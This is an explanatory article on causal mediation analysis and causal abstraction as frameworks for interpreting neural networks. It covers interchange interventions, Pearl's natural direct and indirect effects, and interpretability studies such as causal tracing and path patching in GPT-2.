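# Causal mediation and causal abstraction as frameworks for interpreting neural networks

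## Neural networks as causal systems that can be intervened on

Causal mediation analysis and causal abstraction are two frameworks from the theory of causation used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. In both, a researcher treats the network as a system of causes and effects, alters something inside it, and checks how the output changes.

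Causal mediation analysis and causal abstraction both came from outside neural network research. Mediation analysis uses definitions that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed for causal questions in general. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, date its wider use on networks to 2020, when Vig and colleagues used it to score the causal importance of individual components. Causal abstraction began as a theory of when a coarse description of a system accurately reflects its detailed causal structure. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned it into a method for testing whether a network's causal structure matches that of a simple algorithm.

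Either framework is needed because people can't learn what they want to know about a model, such as whether it treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy, just by following the arithmetic behind its predictions. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab see something of a paradox here, since every number inside the network is open to inspection.

### Layers, activations and transformers

A feedforward network turns one list of numbers into another through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons. A unit multiplies every number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and usually passes the sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the unit's activation. For a given input, the activations of an intermediate layer form a vector, which many papers call a hidden state. A training procedure adjusts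 the weights until the outputs on example inputs come close to the desired ones, and the weights then stay fixed. Engineers choose the layers and the training procedure but not the individual weights, so no one has written down what any particular unit does.

A transformer language model has more parts. It takes a text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The model first converts each token into a vector. Each layer then updates the vectors at all positions in two steps, an attention block followed by an MLP block. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, the layer computes

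h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Each block adds its output to the vectors it receives, so after any number of layers the vectors equal the original token vectors plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Analysing a transformer as a set of components that take their input from the stream and add their output to it goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The equations follow *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation to keep the notation simple.

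Attention blocks move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors of the available positions, converts the match scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average the positions' "value" vectors. It then adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block is a small feedforward network that the model applies to each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into one score per token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

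### The network as a structural causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables in which a function computes each variable from its direct causes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines the deterministic version as a pair consisting of the variables with their possible values and the functions, or mechanisms, one per variable. The functions determine the causal graph, so it does not need to be specified separately. One variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the output of the second variable's function.

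A hard intervention replaces one variable's function with a chosen constant value and leaves all other functions unchanged. The variable no longer depends on its former causes, but everything downstream responds to the new value. A soft intervention replaces the function with a different function instead of a constant.

A network of three hidden units, which Geiger, Lu and colleagues built by hand, is enough to show how this applies. It takes three digits x₁, x₂ and x₃ and returns their sum:

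A = x₁ + x₂, B = x₁ + x₂ + x₃, C = x₃, and Y = 0·A + 1·B + 0·C.

These four equations, together with the inputs, are already a structural causal model. On the input (1, 2, 3), the units take the values A = 3, B = 6 and C = 3, and the output is 6. Fixing B to 10 changes the output to 10 but leaves A and C unchanged, because B is not a cause of either. Fixing A to 100 leaves the output at 6.

A neural network of any size can be treated as a causal model whose variables are the activations and whose functions are defined by the weights and nonlinear steps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a general three-step version, H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂), in which the input X is the only source of randomness. The input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. This also holds for a language model if its output is taken to be the list of next-token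 probabilities, because the random draw of a token happens afterwards.

Neural networks are easier to experiment on than the objects most other sciences study. A researcher can record every activation in a network, then run the same input again with a single change. A medical researcher cannot measure everything that might affect a patient, or both treat and not treat the same person at the same time. Geiger, Lu and colleagues conclude that, for neural networks, the usual difficulties of causal inference that come from unobserved variables "simply do not arise".

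A causal claim about a network depends on the range of inputs considered, since a component that matters for arithmetic may have no effect on other tasks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) therefore defines the causal model as the network together with an input distribution, such as arithmetic prompts or film reviews. It is also unclear which variables to study. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers also study attention heads, whole layers, groups of neurons, or subspaces, which are sets of directions that involve many neurons. A layer of n neurons has 2ⁿ possible groups, even before counting subspaces.

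### What probing can and cannot establish

Before interventions became common, researchers mostly studied activations by probing, a procedure described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021). A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, and labels each input with a property of interest, such as whether a word is a noun. The researcher then trains a classifier, called a probe and usually simple, to predict the property from the activations alone. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the property is decodable from that layer.

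A probe can decode information from activations even if the network does not use that information. The probe is trained separately and plays no part in producing the network's output, so its accuracy does not show what later layers do with the activations. In the three-unit network, a probe on A recovers x₁ + x₂ perfectly and a probe on C recovers x₃ perfectly, but both units have an output weight of zero, so deleting them would never change the output.

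Better probes would not help, as a small change to the network shows. Changing the output weights from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 1) makes Y = A + C. The new network still returns the sum of the three digits, and its hidden units take the same values on every input. Since a probe receives only those values, any probe will score the same on both networks, however much data or computing power went into it. Yet only the second network's output depends on unit A.

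Training often leaves such unused information in real networks. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on data in which a property did not help with the task, and probes could still recover the property from the activations. This happened less in models with less capacity. Geiger, Lu and colleagues compared probes with interventions on a version of BERT, an early transformer, that they had trained to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Probes recovered the relation between the sentences' object phrases at nearly every location tested, but interventions showed that only a few of those locations stored it in a way that affected the answer.

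An untrained network can pass a probing test too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes an experiment on a BERT with random weights, in which a simple probe for positive or negative sentiment still reached nontrivial accuracy on 300 sentences from film reviews. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, and the probe can partly unscramble it. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a partial remedy, which is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the original score. This exposes probes that merely memorise, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the information found by a probe that doesn't memorise. In the BERT comparison, the corrected scores showed the same pattern as the raw ones.

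Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, frame the problem using Pearl's "causal ladder", whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Suppose a probe can predict from some layer whether a chatbot will refuse a request. This association does not show that the layer computes the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations at this layer and the refusal. If a researcher changes the activations and the refusal rate moves, the evidence is interventional and supports a claim about the conditions tested. A claim about which change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that got past its safeguards is counterfactual. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) raises the same objection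 to recent claims about models that reason in their activations instead of in written text.

Probes are still useful for deciding where to look, because they take little compute. The Stanford researchers used them to narrow down the locations worth testing, and Barez and colleagues recommend them for generating hypotheses that an intervention can then check. A researcher can also turn a probe into an intervention by removing the probe's direction from the activations and measuring whether the network's behaviour changes. A change is evidence that the network uses the information, but the lack of one doesn't rule this out, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

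### The interchange intervention

Any hard intervention needs a replacement value. Zero is the simplest choice, but a unit may never take that value in ordinary operation. An interchange intervention instead uses a value that the network produces for another input. The input being run is called the base, and the input that supplies the replacement value is called the source.

1. Choose a location in the network, such as a unit, the output of an attention head, or the residual stream at one layer and token position.
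2. Run the network on the source input and store the activation at that location.
3. Run the network on the base input as far as that location.
4. Replace the activation there with the stored one.
5. Continue the run, so that the network recomputes everything downstream from the replaced value.
6. Compare the output with the ordinary outputs for the base and the source.

In causal terms, this operation is a hard intervention that fixes the chosen variable to the value it would have had under the source input. Many papers call it activation patching, and some call it resampling ablation (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*).

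The base input (1, 2, 3) ordinarily gives an output of 6, and the source input (4, 5, 6) gives 15. The two small networks, which no probe could tell apart, behave differently under intervention.

| Unit replaced | Value stored from the source | Output if Y = B | Output if Y = A + C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6 | 6 |
| A | 9 | 6 | 12 |
| B | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The most informative entry is the 12, which is not the answer to either input. The network should produce it if A holds the sum of the first two digits and the network then adds the third, because the source supplies 4 + 5 and the base supplies 3. Setting A to zero would have given 3, which is enough to show that A matters but is much weaker evidence about what A stands for. The choice of source also matters. With (2, 1, 6) as the source, A would have had the value 3 in both runs, and the swap would have changed nothing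 even in the network that depends on A. Since a single pair of inputs is only one piece of evidence, researchers repeat the operation over many pairs.

In a transformer, each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so replacing one head's output changes the stream at that point by the difference between what the head adds for the source and what it adds for the base. Replacing the whole stream at every position reproduces the source's output, because later layers have no other input. Only partial swaps are therefore informative. For example, suppose the base is "The Louvre is in the city of" and the source is "The Colosseum is in the city of", and we replace the stream in a middle layer at the last token of the landmark's name. If the probability of "Rome" rises and that of "Paris" falls, the activation at that location has a causal effect on the answer.

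### Which parts, and which algorithm

Researchers use this operation to answer two questions. In causal mediation, they want to know which parts of the network transmit an effect. An intermediate variable that transmits an effect is called a mediator, and the analysis separates the indirect effect, which passes through the mediator, from the direct effect, which does not. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal might pass through an internal representation of toxicity, or through a representation of something that merely tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. A model that relies on the representation of toxicity is more likely to behave well on requests unlike those in the test.

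Researchers use causal abstraction to find out which algorithm a network carries out. They start with a small, readable procedure, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", and check whether interventions on the network have the same effects as the matching interventions on the procedure. A list of the parts that matter is not enough to identify the algorithm, because it omits what each part computes and how the results combine.

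The two adding networks always give the same output on ordinary inputs, but they compute it differently. In the first, the whole effect of the input passes through B, and no unit carries the partial sum x₁ + x₂ to the output. In the second, the effect passes through A and C, and the network follows the two-step procedure.

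## Total, direct and indirect effects

When causes interact, there is more than one reasonable way to define how much of an effect passes through one part of a system, so a researcher has to choose a definition before measuring it. Epidemiologists faced this problem long before anyone applied mediation to neural networks. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, describe a trial in which an anti-smoking programme reduces both high blood pressure and heart attacks. A doctor may want to know what fraction of the reduction in heart attacks did not come through blood pressure. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, expressed such questions as comparisons between hypothetical outcomes. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, adopted their definition of a direct effect under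 a new name and extended the approach to any chosen set of causal paths.

### The definitions

Let X be the cause, Y the outcome and M the mediator, and let X change from a reference value of 0 to a value of 1. M(x) is the value M takes when a researcher sets X to x, and Y(x, m) is the value Y takes when the researcher sets X to x and M to m. If the researcher sets only X, M takes the value M(x) and the outcome is Y(x, M(x)). These values are for a single unit, such as one patient or one prompt. Averaging the effects over units gives the effect in a population.

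The total effect is the whole change in the outcome:

TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

For the controlled direct effect, the researcher holds the mediator at one chosen value m and changes X:

CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m).

For the natural direct effect, the researcher also changes X, but leaves the mediator at the value this particular unit would have had under X = 0:

NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)).

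For the natural indirect effect, X stays at 0 and only the mediator changes, to the value it would have had under X = 1:

NIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

Pearl illustrates the last two with sex discrimination in hiring, where X is the applicant's sex (with male as the reference), M is qualifications and Y is the hiring decision. The natural direct effect is the expected change in the hiring of men if employers treated men's applications as though they were women's. The natural indirect effect is the expected change if men had the same qualifications as women but employers still treated them as men. In 1996, a US court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Pearl considers the natural direct effect a literal translation of that test.

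In a neural network, the natural indirect effect is the change in output from an interchange intervention whose base has X = 0 and whose source has X = 1. For the earlier swap in the adding network with Y = A + C, the total effect is 15 − 6 = 9 and the indirect effect through A is 12 − 6 = 6. Running the source input with A held at its base value of 3 gives an output of 9, so the direct effect, which here passes through C, is 9 − 6 = 3. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect, as they always do in a linear system.

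### Why Pearl preferred the natural versions

The controlled direct effect is the easiest direct effect to measure, because an experimenter can randomise both X and M. Pearl objects that it is suited to prescriptive questions rather than descriptive ones. Suppose a drug causes headaches, some patients take aspirin for them, and aspirin changes how well the drug works. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin should look at the controlled effects with and without it. Pearl calls this use prescriptive because the doctor intends to set the aspirin level. A researcher who wants to know how the observed recoveries came about has a descriptive question, so the relevant aspirin level is the one each patient would have chosen anyway.

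The natural and controlled direct effects can differ for the same person. For example, a patient might take aspirin only when given a drug that works for them only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a positive dose is not zero.

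Descriptive questions have practical uses too. A manufacturer who plans to remove the headache side effect needs to know whether the drug would still work. The manufacturer wants to switch off only the causal link from the drug to headaches and let everything else vary as before. Fixing variables at chosen values cannot express this. Setting everyone's headaches to zero, for example, would also remove headaches that have other causes.

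The indirect effect also has no controlled version. Holding M constant blocks the path through M and leaves the direct path open, but the direct path has no variable that a researcher could hold constant to block it. Pearl had written in 2000 that the indirect effect had no operational meaning, and the natural definition later gave it one. This definition matters for neural networks because researchers usually want to know what a component contributes, which is an indirect effect.

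### Interaction

Let M = X and Y = X + M + XM, and let X go from 0 to 1. Four outcomes are enough to compute every effect: Y(0, 0) = 0, Y(1, 0) = 1, Y(0, 1) = 1 and Y(1, 1) = 3.

The total effect is 3 − 0 = 3. The natural direct effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 1, and the natural indirect effect is Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) = 1. Their sum is 1 less than the total effect because the product XM contributes only when X and M are both 1. That happens in the ordinary run with X = 1, but not in the two mixed runs, where either X or M is 0. With the mediator held at m, the controlled direct effect is 1 + m, which is 1 when m = 0 and 2 when m = 1.

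The statistician Tyler VanderWeele treats this remainder as a separate effect, the mediated interaction. In the notation of *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, it is Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0, M(0)), which here is 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1.

Pearl's own identity has no remainder, but it uses the change in X in both directions:

TE(0→1) = NDE(0→1) − NIE(1→0).

The identity follows from adding and subtracting Y(1, M(0)) in the definition of the total effect, which splits it into the natural direct effect plus Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). The second part is the natural indirect effect of the reverse transition with its sign changed. In the example, the direct effect is 1 and the reverse indirect effect is Y(1, 0) − Y(1, 1) = 1 − 3 = −2, so the total is 1 − (−2) = 3. In a linear model, reversing the transition only changes the sign of an effect, so the total effect is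 the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

Robins and Greenland called Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) the total indirect effect and paired it with the pure direct effect, which Pearl calls the natural direct effect. This pairing counts the interaction as part of the indirect effect, so the split is 1 direct and 2 indirect. It is equally correct to count the interaction as part of the direct effect, which gives 2 direct and 1 indirect. The term "natural indirect effect" is ambiguous. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) uses it for the quantity that equals 2 in this example, while Pearl uses it for the one that equals 1.

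How much this matters depends on how X and M combine. In all four rows below, M = X and X goes from 0 to 1.

| Outcome function | TE | NDE | NIE, 0→1 | Total indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X + M | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = X + M + XM | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Y = XM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Y = max(X, M) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third row matches an example by Pearl and Mackenzie, which *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells. A drug activates a protein in the body, and the two then attack the disease together. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so both natural effects are zero even though the treatment works. In the last row, either cause is enough on its own, so the natural effects add up to twice the total effect.

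### Effects along chosen paths

When there are several mediators, a researcher may want to measure the effect of X along only one route. Pearl defines such path-specific effects by selecting a set of edges in the causal graph. Each function in the model receives its usual inputs along the selected edges, and these can change with X. Along the other edges, it receives the values those inputs would have had under the reference value of X. The path-specific effect is the total effect of X in this modified model.

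Suppose M₁ = X, M₂ = M₁ + X and Y = M₁ + M₂ + M₁M₂. When X goes from 0 to 1, M₁ rises from 0 to 1, M₂ from 0 to 2 and Y from 0 to 5. To isolate the path X → M₁ → M₂ → Y, we compute M₂ from the new M₁ and the old X, which gives M₂ = 1. We then compute Y from this M₂ and the old M₁, which gives Y = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The paths X → M₁ → Y and X → M₂ → Y also have effects of 1 each. The three path effects therefore add up to 3, while the total effect is 5.

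*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* notes that path-specific effects with a common baseline do not in general sum to the total effect. Switching the paths on one at a time gives effects that do sum to the total, but each path's share then depends on the order. In the example, the path X → M₁ → Y contributes 1 if the researcher switches it on first and 3 if they switch it on last.

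If the functions of a causal model are known, each selection of edges has a well-defined effect, because the definition only specifies which values to feed into which function. But the selection depends on the graph, since an edge that looks direct in a coarse graph may become several paths when the researcher adds variables.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found a simple graphical test for whether experiments can identify a path-specific effect when the functions are unknown. Experiments cannot identify the effect if some variable other than X passes on X's influence along a selected path and would also have to behave, along another path to Y, as if X had never changed. They call such a variable a recanting witness, because it has to respond to two different values of X. In the example above, M₁ is a recanting witness because it passes 1 to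 M₂ and 0 to Y. If there is no recanting witness and there are no hidden common causes, experiments can identify the effect.

Their medical example concerns AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. Researchers cannot in general isolate AZT's effect on survival with the influence of antibiotics held at its no-AZT level, because pneumonia would have to be present when it affects survival directly and absent when it leads to antibiotics. They can isolate the corresponding effect for painkillers, because headaches in the model affect survival only through painkillers.

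### Two incompatible worlds

Even the plain natural effects are hard to measure in people. A randomised trial can estimate the averages of Y(0, M(0)) and Y(1, M(1)), since these are the ordinary outcomes without and with treatment. But the natural effects also depend on Y(1, M(0)), the outcome if a patient received the treatment but had the mediator value they would have had without it. No one can observe that value once the patient has received the treatment.

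Robins and Greenland showed that even a crossover trial, which gives each patient both conditions in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions if the experimenter randomises only the exposure. A trial that also randomises an intervention to block the mediator's effect can separate them, but only if exposure and mediator never interact.

The usual solution is to assume that Y(1, m) is statistically independent of M(0), possibly within groups of similar people. Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption, because one variable belongs to a world with the treatment and the other to a world without it. Together with the more ordinary assumption of no confounding, it yields what Pearl calls the mediation formula:

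E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y | X = 1, M = m] · P(M = m | X = 0).

The formula takes the average outcome of treated patients at each level of the mediator and weights it by how common that level is among untreated patients.

A small example shows how much the result can depend on the cross-world assumption. Suppose half of untreated patients take aspirin and half of untreated patients recover. Among treated patients, the recovery rate is one half both with and without aspirin. The formula then gives a natural direct effect of zero. Andrews and Didelez also give bounds that hold without the assumption. With these numbers, the effect could lie anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5, and a larger trial would not narrow that range. If every patient received the drug but took aspirin only if they would have taken it untreated, everyone might recover, or no one might.

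*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) points out that randomisation cannot guarantee the assumption and that no data can falsify it. Andrews and Didelez describe how it could fail unnoticed in a study of knee replacement, where walking speed is the mediator and quality of life is the outcome. They imagine a gene that slows people down only if they keep their natural knee and causes worse scarring only if they have surgery. The gene affects both walking speed without surgery and quality of life after surgery, which breaks the assumption. But it never affects both under the same treatment, so the ordinary no-confounding conditions all hold.

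Pearl's models imply cross-world independence because they treat the unobserved influences on different variables as independent. Robins and Richardson objected that no randomised experiment could test this assumption even in principle, which conflicts with the statisticians' slogan "no causation without manipulation". Pearl accepts the point but regards causation as more basic than intervention. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) still describes cross-world independence as the most controversial of the assumptions. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) reviews an alternative, which is to suppose that the treatment has two components, one for each pathway, that a researcher could administer separately. The effects of the components then need no cross-world assumption, but researchers have to argue that such components exist.

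### What a network makes computable, and what it leaves open

Almost none of this difficulty carries over to neural networks. A researcher can run the network with X = 0, store M(0), then run it with X = 1 while holding the mediator at the stored value. The output is Y(1, M(0)) for that same input. The first run does not affect the second, and the researcher can set the mediator exactly, whereas no one can observe one patient both with and without treatment. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, point out that this "fundamental problem of causal inference" therefore does not apply to networks. Recanting witnesses do not prevent the analysis either, since the researcher can send one stored value down one path and a different one down another. The effects on the tested inputs may still not be typical of other inputs.

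A researcher has to choose a mediator before calculating its effect, and even an exact result can be irrelevant to the question being studied. Suppose X affects M₁, M₁ affects M₂, and Y depends only on M₂. Each mediator then carries the entire effect, so their shares add up to 200 per cent. If instead Y = M₁M₂ and both mediators equal X, each has a natural indirect effect of zero, but together they carry the entire effect. The effects of individual components therefore need not sum to the total effect, and a low score does not show that a component is irrelevant.

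The pair of inputs determines which total effect the researcher divides into direct and indirect effects. Changing "nurse" to "man" in a prompt, as Vig and colleagues did to study gender bias, is a different contrast from changing "nurse" to "doctor", and a component may matter for only one of them. Averaging over many pairs can also hide effects, because a component that raises the output for half of the pairs and lowers it equally for the rest has an average effect of zero. Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" more broadly, for the change in output after setting a mediator to any alternative value, including zero or a mean over many inputs. Pearl's natural indirect effect requires setting the mediator to the value it takes on the other input of the pair.

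The outcome measure also affects the result. Pearl uses differences but mentions ratios and proportional differences as alternatives. In the example with Y = X + M + XM, Y + 1 equals (1 + X)(1 + M), so a researcher who measures log₂(Y + 1) instead of Y finds a total effect of 2, a direct effect of 1, an indirect effect of 1 and no interaction. The same choice arises with language models, which convert scores into probabilities with a nonlinear function. Two components whose contributions add up in the scores will usually interact in the probabilities. Some interactions remain on every scale. With Y = XM, three of the four possible outcomes are equal, so both natural effects stay at zero whatever function of Y the researcher measures.

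Finally, the researcher chooses the direction of the swap. Putting the mediator's X = 1 value into the X = 0 run tests whether changing the mediator alone is enough to move the output. Putting the X = 0 value into the X = 1 run tests whether the output depends on the mediator's change when everything else has changed. For Y = XM, the first swap has no effect and the second removes the whole effect. For Y = max(X, M), the first swap produces the whole effect and the second changes nothing, because X = 1 is enough to keep the output at 1. A researcher who tries only one direction will miss the mediator in one of these two systems.

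## Finding the components that carry an effect in a language model

To measure an indirect effect in a language model, a researcher must choose two versions of a prompt, a number that summarises the output, and a set of components to test. Vig and colleagues made these choices in a 2020 study of gender bias, and most later methods change one or two of them.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues gave prompts such as "The nurse said that" to GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Their outcome is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the pronoun that fits it. For the nurse prompt, this is

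y = p(he) / p(she).

When y is 1, the model has no preference, and when y is below 1, it leans towards the stereotype. The set-gender intervention replaces the profession with a gendered word that goes against the stereotype, so "nurse" becomes "man" and "doctor" becomes "woman". In the paper's example, the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", so y is about 0.14. After "The man said that", it gives them 31.5% and 2.4%, so y is about 13.1. The paper measures effects as proportional changes because y varies widely between prompts, so the total effect here is 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6.

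Part of this effect comes from the ordinary English use of "he" to refer to a man. A model with no bias about nurses would start from y = 1 but would still favour "he" after "The man said that", giving a total effect of about 12. The indirect effects therefore show which components carry gender information to the pronoun, only some of which is stereotypical.

To test neurons, the researchers kept the nurse prompt and set a neuron at the profession word to the value it takes for "man". They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 prompts. To test attention heads, they used sentences from two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". That sentence could continue with "was caring" if "she" is the nurse or "was screaming" if "she" is the farmer. The intervention for heads changes "she" to "he", and the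 mediator is a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the earlier words.

The average total effect on the profession prompts was 112 in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, and 225 in the largest version, which has about 1.5 billion. A copy of GPT-2 small with random weights scored 0.12, so the effect comes from training, not the architecture. On Winobias, the effect was 0.12 in the smallest model, 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and 1.05 in the largest model. These Winobias figures exclude examples with a negative total effect and those in the lowest quarter of the positive ones. On the full set, the figure for GPT-2 small drops to 0.12.

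The indirect effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers added them one at a time to the set being swapped, always choosing the head that increased the joint effect most. Swapping ten heads was enough to match the effect of swapping all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. About 4% of the neurons matched the effect of swapping every neuron, and more than half of those were in the word embeddings and the first layer. Many of the remaining components reduced the effect when the researchers added them, so the figure for the whole model is the net result of increases and decreases.

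The separate effects of the heads added up to nearly their joint effect, with gaps between 0.7% and 11.3%. For the neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects summed to only 4.0, while swapping them all together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons work synergistically, but measuring effects as proportional changes in y could produce much of this gap. If ten neurons each multiply y by 1.5, their separate effects sum to 5, and their joint effect is 1.5¹⁰ − 1, or about 57. If effects were measured as changes in log y instead, the separate effects of these ten neurons would sum exactly to their joint effect.

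The effect was also concentrated in a few attention heads in Transformer-XL and XLNet, two other models that predicted text from left to right in these tests. BERT, which fills in masked words, showed this concentration under some methods of scoring multi-word continuations but not others.

### Subject–verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the same method to subject-verb agreement, where one verb form is correct. After "The athlete", for example, the model should prefer "confuses" to "confuse". The outcome is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, and the intervention changes the subject from singular to plural or the reverse. They tested six sentence structures with 300 prompts each.

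When the verb directly followed its subject, total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, far above those for gender bias. An adverb between subject and verb, as in "The kids gently admire", raised the effect further, while another noun between them, as in "The mother behind the cars approves", lowered it. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects.

The researchers then calculated the indirect effect of every neuron and averaged the largest 5% in each layer. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects in GPT-2 kept rising towards the last layers. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Transformer-XL showed the same two patterns, and XLNet showed only the second. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the two patterns as two mechanisms for agreement, one of which operates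 only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

The architecture may account for part of this contrast. Suppose the swap takes place at the subject's position, as it did at the profession word in the gender study. If the subject is the last word of the prompt, a last-layer neuron at that position feeds directly into the prediction. If other words follow, attention has to carry the neuron's value to the last position. No attention block remains after the last layer, so the effects would have to fall to zero there whatever mechanism the model used. The overlap between the most important neurons for different sentence structures is more informative, because it compares neurons within one layer. In a late layer of GPT-2 medium, structures that linguists would consider similar shared more of these neurons than dissimilar ones did.

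### Causal tracing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a model stores facts. A prompt about a fact such as the location of the Space Needle has no natural counterpart that differs in one word and has the opposite answer, so they made the second version by adding noise to the first. Their method, causal tracing, uses three runs.

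1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers store every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restoration run, they repeat the corrupted run but put one stored activation back, at one layer and one token.

The indirect effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The restoration run is an interchange intervention with the noised prompt as the base and the clean prompt as the source. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so no text would produce the base input.

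Across 1,000 facts in the largest GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations near the end of the network at the last token of the prompt also had large effects, as expected so close to the prediction. The new finding was the earlier site in the middle layers. When the researchers restored attention and MLP outputs separately, the MLPs at this site had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention.

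Meng and colleagues also measured a path-specific effect to test the role of the MLPs. They restored an activation but held the later MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values, so the restored activation could not act through them. Activations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead produced no such change. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs look up stored properties of the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the last position.

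To test this, they designed an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats one weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that converts key vectors into value vectors. They compute a key k for the subject, search for a value v that makes the model produce the new answer, and change W so that Wk = v while altering its output for other keys as little as possible. On a standard test of 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the target answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

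### Path patching and the indirect object circuit

In the methods described so far, a swapped value influences everything downstream, so a large indirect effect does not show which later components use that value. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to trace the effect of one component on another. The paper applied it to indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model completes a sentence that contains two names, one of them twice. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The outcome measure is the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, and it averaged 3.56.

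The source for each sentence is the same sentence with its names replaced by three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats. Path patching goes from an attention head to a receiver, which may be a later head or the output.

1. Run the base and source sentences and store the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the base again with the chosen head's output from the source, and hold all other heads at their base values. The change can then reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs.
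3. Record what the receiver gets as input in this run.
4. Run the base once more with that input to the receiver, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. They found three heads in layers 9 and 10 with a large positive effect on the output, which they named name movers because they attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the prediction. Two other heads pushed the output away from the correct answer. Next they looked for heads acting through the name movers and found four in layers 7 and 8 that change where the name movers attend. These S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first. Working back from the S-inhibition heads, they found heads that detect the repetition at the second "John" and mark where the name appeared before.

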